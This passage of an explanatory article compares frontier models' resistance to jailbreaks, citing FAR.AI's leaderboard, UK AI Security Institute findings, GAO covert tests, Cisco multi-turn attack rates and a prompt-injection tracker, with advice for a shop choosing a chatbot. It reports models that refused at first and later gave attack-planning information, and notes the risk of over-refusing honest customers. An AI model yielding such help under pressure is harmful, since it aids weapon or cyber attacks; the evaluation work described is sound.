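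Passing shows only that a model resists a sample of known methods, and fixed tests can badly underestimate an attacker who adapts. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 either. But earlier in the year, according to The Decoder, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI updated its safeguards before FAR.AI's test, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

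OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the software vendor Penligent. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had far more access than ordinary customers get.

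Simpler methods can work too. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first but later gave information that the auditors judged viable for planning attacks.

The standard could also become less useful if companies train their models on these 67 techniques, because a model could then pass without being much better at resisting new ones. FAR.AI will therefore have to keep changing the attacks, as it says it intends to.

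### How independent the tester is

FAR.AI has worked with some of the companies it ranks. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards, and that FAR.AI's findings led both OpenAI and Google to make fixes. The newsletter doesn't mention payment.

This calls for some caution about OpenAI's good result, since its safeguards may be better prepared for FAR.AI's methods than for other people's. But Google had made fixes too and still did badly, so cooperation alone doesn't explain the ranking. FAR.AI gave all four companies the full findings before publication so they could correct errors.

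Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since the grader checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct. But his argument is a poor defence of 249 universal jailbreaks. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards.

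Other tests put the companies in a broadly similar order. The security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models it added to its leaderboard in August. In Cisco's test of older models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 25% against GPT-5.4 and about 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, about 8%, but FAR.AI didn't test any Amazon models.

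### The weakest model sets the price

Someone who wants help with a weapon can try several companies' models. If Anthropic made Fable 5 so secure that finding a jailbreak cost $1 million, an attacker could still find one for Grok 4.5 for about $58. Improving the safeguards on the best-protected model therefore does little to prevent harm that the least-protected model can also assist with.

They matter more when the strongest model can do things the others can't. An attacker who needs a software flaw that only Fable 5 could find won't get it by jailbreaking Grok 4.5.

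Some models are even easier to jailbreak than Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers bypassed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests sent directly and up to 99.4% of those sent with a jailbreak, so tests that used only direct requests would have made it look very safe.

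The garden shop can't do much about this. A customer who wants weapon instructions doesn't need the shop's chatbot, because he can rent a weaker model himself. Blocking such requests mainly protects the shop's reputation and its account with the model's provider. Those are good reasons to block them, but they don't justify turning away large numbers of honest customers.

### Newer models and the developer's choice

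FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but in mid-November *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results. All four companies have since released newer models.

The best recent comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies but says it funds its public tests itself. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against indirect prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind, while the rate for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Indirect prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaks about weapons, so Google's result doesn't show that Gemini 4 resists those. In the tracker's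 tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure.

A developer should therefore look for results on the exact model they use and the kind of attack that matters to their application. The model's settings matter too. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, which generally makes models harder to jailbreak. When Cisco switched on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell from 88% to 43%. A developer who turns reasoning down to save money may get much less protection than they would expect from a leaderboard.

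If the shop chooses a model that did badly in FAR.AI's test, it should add its own filters for weapons and cyberattacks. If the model did well, the shop could work on its refund rules instead. The test didn't cover refunds, invented discounts or rude poems, so the shop has to test for those whichever model it rents.
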